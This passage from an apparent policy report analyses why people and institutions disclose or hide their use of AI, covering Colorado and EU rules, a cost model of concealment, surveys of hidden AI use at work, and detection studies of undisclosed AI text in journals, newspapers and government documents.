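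Colorado passed a broader law in the same year, covering jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and government services. As passed, it requires organisations to tell people before an AI system makes a consequential decision about them or is a "substantial factor" in one. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must explain the reasons and how far AI contributed, and give them a chance to correct wrong data and appeal, to a human where that is feasible. A "substantial factor" is one that assists the decision and could change its outcome, which is a lower bar than New York's. Before the law took effect, the state delayed its start from February to June 2026, and businesses kept pressing for a narrower law. The 2024 text therefore shows what its sponsors wanted, but may not reflect what Colorado employers must now disclose.

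The European Union's AI Act imposes the widest duties. It classes AI systems used in hiring, access to public benefits and the administration of justice, among other areas, as high-risk. An organisation that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before bringing one into the workplace. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Such an explanation is closer to the individual reasons that narrowed the fairness gap in the German experiment on official letters than to anything in the New York law.

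These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force days earlier and postponed the high-risk rules, the National Law Review reported in July. The rules for uses such as hiring and benefits now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, on August 2, 2028. The Act's separate duty to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system is not a high-risk rule and began in August 2026. For now, a job applicant in Paris should learn if an AI system is interviewing her, but the Act doesn't yet require anyone to tell her if one ranked her CV.

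The definitions will matter in Europe too. A company that supplies a hiring system can decide that the system isn't high-risk if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, doesn't materially influence the decision, and doesn't build profiles of individuals. Suppliers that want to sell to nervous employers will have a strong incentive to describe their products that way, and regulators will have to look at how recruiters use the products to find out whether the description is true.

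## Whether the cost of disclosure leads institutions to hide AI use

A narrow legal definition, cautious lawyers and too few staff could explain the missing disclosures in New York and Britain without any fear of public reaction. But announcing AI use often reduces trust, so an institution that wants people to accept its decisions has a motive to say nothing. The strength of that motive depends on how likely exposure is and how much it would hurt the institution.

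### When hiding pays

Suppose a benefits office drafts its decision letters with AI and counts its losses in points of perceived legitimacy. If it tells claimants, it loses d points for certain. If it keeps quiet, it loses nothing unless somebody else reveals the AI, which happens with probability p and costs e points. A disclosure mandate adds a penalty, s, to the cost of exposure. Hiding therefore costs p × (e + s) on average, and it is cheaper than disclosing whenever

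p < d / (e + s)

Suppose an institution loses 10 points if it discloses its AI use and 20 if it hides that use and is exposed. Without a mandate, hiding has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of exposure is below 10/20, or 50%. If a mandate adds an 80-point penalty for institutions caught hiding AI use, the threshold falls to 10/100, or 10%.

These numbers are invented, but the ratio of d to e is realistic. In Schilke and Reimann's figures, disclosing AI use lowers trust by 0.81 and being found out lowers it by a further 0.64, so hiding it loses less trust on average than disclosing it if the chance of exposure is below about 56%.

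A penalty deters offices from hiding AI use only if the regulator imposes it. If the regulator punishes one exposed office in ten, a penalty of 80 averages 8 per exposed office.

| Average penalty after exposure | Hiding pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 36% |
| 80 | 10% |
| 980 | 1% |

New York is probably near the top of this table, because most test complaints about hiring tools never reached the department that issues the fines.

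The calculation leaves out people who disclose because they think they should. The Cartagena judge and the English tax judge both described their AI use when no rule required it.

### Careful users have the best reason to stay silent

In the New Jersey, Mississippi and Quebec cases, invented quotations or citations revealed the AI use. If that is the usual route to exposure, p, the chance of being exposed, depends mostly on how careless the user is. Suppose the mandate carries a penalty of 80 points. A judge who pastes in whatever the chatbot produces and has a 40% chance of exposure loses 40 points on average by hiding AI use, compared with 10 by disclosing it. A judge who checks every citation and has a 1% chance of exposure loses only 1 point on average by hiding it. The penalty would have to reach 980 points to make disclosure worthwhile for the careful judge, and no legislature is likely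 to impose that for failing to disclose an AI-generated summary.

The careless judge has more to gain from disclosing but probably doesn't know it. Someone who never checks citations doesn't know how many are false, and Judge Neals didn't know that his intern had used ChatGPT. The penalty may therefore not change what either of them does.

People who check AI output carefully also get little credit for it. In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) argues that a statement about AI use records what the tool did, but can't establish whether the person understood the result and can defend it. He cites an experiment in which 402 Americans trusted a researcher less for delegating work to a language model than for delegating it to a doctoral student. The participants weren't told whether the researcher had checked the output. Someone who reads a short AI notice in a court ruling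 also can't tell whether the judge checked the output, so a careful judge could lose as much trust as one who checked nothing.

Better models make hiding AI use even more attractive. A model that invents fewer cases leaves fewer traces, so p, the chance of detection, falls. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) find another reason in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, using a mathematical model of platforms such as YouTube that require creators to label AI content. Each creator can work without AI, use it and label it, or use it and hide it. Viewers value labelled content less, by an amount that varies between creators. Detection software catches some of the hidden AI use. Viewers then value that content even less, and the platform imposes a penalty.

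In the example that Wu and colleagues chart, the detection software is right 60% of the time, and exposure takes a further 20% off the content's value. If the AI's work is as good as a human's and there is no penalty, hiding AI use beats labelling it for every creator whose audience would value the labelled version at less than 77% of its worth. A penalty equal to a fifth of what human-made content earns lowers that threshold to 54%. If the AI's output then becomes twice as good, the threshold rises to 65%, because creators who hide AI use and escape detection have more to gain.

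Creators can avoid AI, label it or hide it. When all three choices occur, those whose audiences mind AI most avoid it, those whose audiences mind it least label it, and those in between hide it. As the AI improves, the platform's most profitable penalty for hiding it eventually falls to zero. This last result doesn't apply to a court, which has no advertising revenue to protect.

### Will people read silence as bad news?

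Economists have a reason to expect disclosure anyway. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued, in separate papers, that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will do so, because buyers assume the worst about anyone who keeps quiet. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts this idea to AI output and calls the resulting process "unraveling".

Suppose four benefits offices use AI to different degrees and can prove how much. If claimants knew the truth, they would rate the offices' legitimacy at 80, 70, 50 and 20. If no office discloses its AI use, claimants assume the average, 55, so the office that would be rated 80 gains by showing its records. Claimants then expect the other three to average about 47, so the office that would be rated 70 shows its records too. That lowers the expected average of the last two to 35, and the office that would be rated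 50 also discloses. The last office gains nothing by disclosing, but claimants can now infer its rating of 20 from its silence, so they learn the truth about all four offices without a law requiring disclosure.

According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure is still possible when disclosing has a cost, as long as that cost never exceeds the value of the information. Higher costs can lead to partial disclosure, as in the models that Jovanovic and Verrecchia published in the early 1980s, where only those with good enough news disclose it.

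When disclosure has a cost, an office's choice can also depend on what claimants expect. Suppose each office loses 20 points by opening its records. The offices worth 80 and 70 still disclose, while the office worth 50 would be left with 30. If claimants expect that office to disclose, they will assume a silent office is the worst one and rate it 20, so it discloses. If they expect it to keep quiet, they will rate both silent offices at 35, so it keeps quiet. Custom could settle which of these happens. In England, nobody expects judges to describe their preparatory work, so readers can infer nothing from the lack of an AI notice in a judgment.

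The argument has a deeper problem when applied to AI use, because it depends on the office with the best news disclosing first. To many claimants the best news would be that the office used no AI, and an office can't prove that. It can log what its staff do with a chatbot on their work computers, but not on their phones. An office that relies on AI can also print "we do not use AI" on its letters, so an honest office gains little by printing it. If the honest office says nothing, claimants can't distinguish it from an office that uses AI and stays silent, so they have no reason to think worse of either.

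The job-matching experiment fits this account, since jobseekers who were told nothing about the source behaved as if a human had done the matching. But readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study grew suspicious of abstracts without a disclosure statement, so people don't always assume that undisclosed work is human.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets in which buyers can't judge an AI system's quality, reviews evidence that unravelling is often incomplete even for facts that sellers can prove. When nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthy food tend to use them and makers of unhealthy food often don't. Compulsory labels revealed the unfavourable information and changed what people bought. AI developers can similarly choose which test results to publish about their own systems. The pattern looks similar in New York, where employers published hardly any hiring audits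 with poor results.

### What people admit to hiding

There is good evidence that individuals conceal their AI use, partly because they fear judgment. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four online experiments with more than 4,400 people, which *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) also describes. In the first, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using the AI tool expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to tell others about the tool.

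The fear was justified. In the second experiment, 1,215 people rated fictional employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They saw the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation. In the third, 1,718 people chose between candidates for a task and were paid according to how well their chosen candidate did. Those who didn't use AI tended to avoid candidates who did, while frequent users tended to prefer them.

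In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails, and evaluators rated AI users slightly better suited than other candidates. Few people are likely to see judging a bail application as that kind of job, though they might see sorting documents that way. Reif also notes that the participants were judging strangers, so a worker with a long record of effort might lose less.

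Other studies find the same fear in particular professions. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), engineers who reviewed identical code rated its author's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped. In *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*, the strongest predictors of concealment among consultants were anxiety about disclosing AI use and fear of looking less competent. *Why Hide AI Use?* found that marketing staff who kept quiet about AI tended to fear a bad evaluation, distrust their managers or work under unclear rules. Surveys like these can't show that the fear caused the silence, since someone who has hidden AI use for months may become anxious about admitting it.

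The most widely quoted figure comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), in which 57% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that weren't transparent. This figure combines two questions, one about whether employees avoided revealing their use of AI tools and one about whether they presented AI-generated content as their own. The workplace questions went to more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*.

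The figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it includes people who answered "rarely". Around 40% had done either of these things at least sometimes. The questions also don't distinguish a worker who let AI correct her spelling and didn't mention it from one who passed off a whole AI-written report as her own. On the other hand, some people probably didn't admit to hiding their AI use, even in an anonymous survey, and the researchers think the figures may be too low.

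Bans don't seem to prevent hidden AI use. Among employees whose employers had banned generative AI, 67% had uploaded company information or copyrighted material to a public AI tool, compared with 33% of those whose employers had no policy. Employers may have imposed bans because staff were already doing this, so the bans didn't necessarily cause the higher rate. But workers who break a ban have another reason to hide their AI use.

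Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* seems to contradict this. The company, which sells workplace software, reports that roughly three in four American knowledge workers are open with managers and peers about using AI. Both findings could be true, since a worker can tell her manager that she uses ChatGPT without saying which paragraphs it wrote. In Atlassian's experiment, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for an important project if the colleague had disclosed AI use, even though the work was identical.

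### 76 papers out of 75,172

Workplace surveys depend on what people admit, but academic publishing lets researchers compare disclosure rules with what people publish. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had an AI policy, nearly always one requiring authors to disclose AI use. They searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found disclosures in 76, or 0.1%.

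He and Bu estimated actual AI use with a statistical method that measures AI-written text across large groups of papers but can't identify which papers contain it. In the first quarter of 2025, the estimated share of AI content was about 40 times the share of papers that disclosed any AI use. AI writing had also grown as quickly in journals with an AI policy as in those without one.

The true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but some journals want them in a separate statement before the references, in the cover letter or in the submission system. Some authors may have used AI only to polish their English, and the software can misclassify formulaic prose or a non-native writer's style as AI-generated. Many policies were also new, and papers take months to appear. Together, these factors probably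 don't account for a gap that large. The disclosure rate was rising, from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

He and Bu suggest that authors don't know the rules, can't tell how much use they must report, or worry that editors and reviewers will doubt their originality. Their data can't separate these reasons, so although the journal figures show that a mandate without checks produces few disclosures, they don't show that fear is the cause.

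Some writers may think there is nothing to disclose. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people to judge invented cases as either a reader or a writer. Readers thought disclosure more necessary than writers did. When the writer had let the AI lead instead of steering it, readers thought disclosure more necessary, but writers thought it less necessary. An official who lets AI do most of the thinking might therefore see less need to disclose it than one who steers it.

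### From employees to institutions

All this evidence is about people protecting their own reputations, which they can often do alone. When an agency buys a scoring system, there are contracts and invoices, and staff know about it. If 20 people know and each has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 33%. That is well above the 10% threshold under a mandate with a real penalty. Hiding AI use is therefore riskier for an agency than for a judge who uses a chatbot privately.

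Disclosure may also do less harm to a welfare agency, because claimants who trust it less can't go to a different one. But agencies also answer to politicians, and Amsterdam's experience shows how hard it is to defend a system whose faults are public.

Evidence about employees therefore applies best to individual officials who use chatbots, such as judges, clerks, arbitrators and caseworkers. When they hide this use, their institution can't disclose it either, because it doesn't know about it.

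Undisclosed AI use by institutions has been studied most in newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 American papers through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged about 9% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. They then read 200 flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 outlets they checked, 186 had no public policy on AI, and two had banned it.

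False alarms can't explain the 9%. In an outside test, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 150 of these articles, but it flagged some 17,000. The outside test matters because Pangram's makers took part in the study. The reason the AI use went undisclosed is less certain. An editor may have decided not to tell readers, or a reporter may not have told the editor. The second is more likely at a paper that bans AI.

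Government documents show similar signs of AI use. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) applied the same program to more than 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. In 2021 almost none of the text looked AI-generated. By 2026 four of the sources showed clear signs of it, including China's internet regulator and a US Army journal. White House science policy releases and AI-related documents in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, showed none. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) found a steady rise in undisclosed AI text in British and Swedish parliamentary documents since 2022. The guidance on disclosure there is vague, so this use of AI didn't necessarily break any rule.

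These studies cover what institutions write, but people facing a decision care more about how the institution decides. The Melbourne and KPMG survey came closer to this with one question, which asked employees at organisations that use AI whether people there are told when AI makes or informs decisions about them. In advanced economies 50% agreed, compared with 67% in emerging economies. The rest may have disagreed, been neutral or not known, and employees may be wrong about what their employer tells applicants. Still, many organisations evidently haven't made their disclosures clear even to their own staff.

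Staff who hide AI use because they fear losing legitimacy are well documented, as are institutions that publish AI-generated text without saying so. But nobody has shown that institutions stay silent for the same reason. They might see no duty to disclose, have no policy, or not know how their staff use AI.

### Why the known cases prove so little

Better evidence is hard to get because hidden AI use comes to light mostly when it fails. Suppose litigants exposed two judges last year. The chance of exposure was 0.2% if 1,000 judges had quietly used AI, but 20% if ten had. The known cases would be the same either way, yet once a mandate carries a serious penalty, the choice between disclosing and hiding AI use depends on which rate is right.

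Exposed cases of hidden AI use are also unrepresentative. A judge who hid her AI use and made no mistakes never appears among them, so anyone who studies only these cases will conclude that people who hide AI use are careless, and may also conclude that hiding it usually ends badly.

Detection software partly solves this problem because it doesn't depend on errors or confessions. It would also change the incentive. If a routine scan gave the careful judge a 30% chance of exposure, she would lose 30 points on average by hiding her AI use under the mandate, instead of 1, and would lose less by disclosing it. But detectors can lead to false accusations, and writers can evade them by editing. Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend using them to follow trends, not to make confident claims about single documents. Detectors also analyse only text, so they would miss a judge who let AI summarise the evidence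 and then wrote every word herself.

Researchers can also use a list experiment to estimate hidden AI use without requiring anyone to confess. One group sees a list of harmless statements and says only how many are true of them, not which. Another group sees the same list plus "I have used AI in a ruling without saying so". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30% have done it. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used a double version of this method on 1,996 paid survey participants, and asked another 504 directly whether they had used AI to help complete a study.

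With only the 112 federal judges who answered the Northwestern survey, a simple list experiment would have a margin of error well over 30 percentage points. Researchers would have to combine judges from several countries or survey a larger group, such as arbitrators or caseworkers.

### Other ways to avoid the cost

An institution that wants neither to disclose its AI use nor to hide it can stop using the tool, as one New York employer did with covered software for jobs in the city. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, measured the same response in a field experiment with 450 freelancers. They sorted images into categories, and an AI recommended an answer after they had made their first choice. A human resources specialist then evaluated them, and the best could return for double pay. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for a randomly chosen group, also how often they had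 switched to the AI's answer. The workers in that group knew the specialist would see this.

Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their use of AI was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% because they wanted to avoid looking dependent on the AI. They did this even though they knew the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task. Telling them that the specialist knew about their strong track records didn't help.

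Their fear was reasonable, because when Almog later had workers rate each other for a share of the rewards, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. Almog also cites research in which American judges changed how they used algorithmic recommendations when public scrutiny increased, but the scrutiny came with re-election campaigns, which could have caused the change.

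An effective disclosure mandate could make decisions worse if it leads officials to drop a tool that would have caught their mistakes. An official will drop a tool when its benefit to her is smaller than both the harm to her from disclosing its use and the expected harm from hiding it. Claimants gain if the tool she drops was a bad one.

Institutions can ask for consent as well as disclose their AI use, as the AAA does with its AI arbitrator. People who accept have little ground for complaint later, and those who refuse get a human. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 86% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if people could opt out of having their data used, the highest figure for any safeguard listed. But opting out of data use is not the same as refusing an AI-assisted decision, and a court can't let defendants choose how a judge prepares for every hearing. Providing a human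 alternative also costs money, and institutions often adopt AI to save money.

Some institutions can advertise their AI use instead of hiding it. The women in the web developer experiment were more likely to finish their applications when they expected AI to assess them, so for them d was negative and the employer had a reason to mention the AI. An agency might find the same among people who expect its officials to be biased. But Schilke and Reimann found that investors trusted firms less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, so an institution would need to test the message on its own public first. Advertised claims are also as hard to check as silence. An office can advertise a fair algorithm that its staff ignore, or promise careful human review when its reviewers spend ten seconds on each case.
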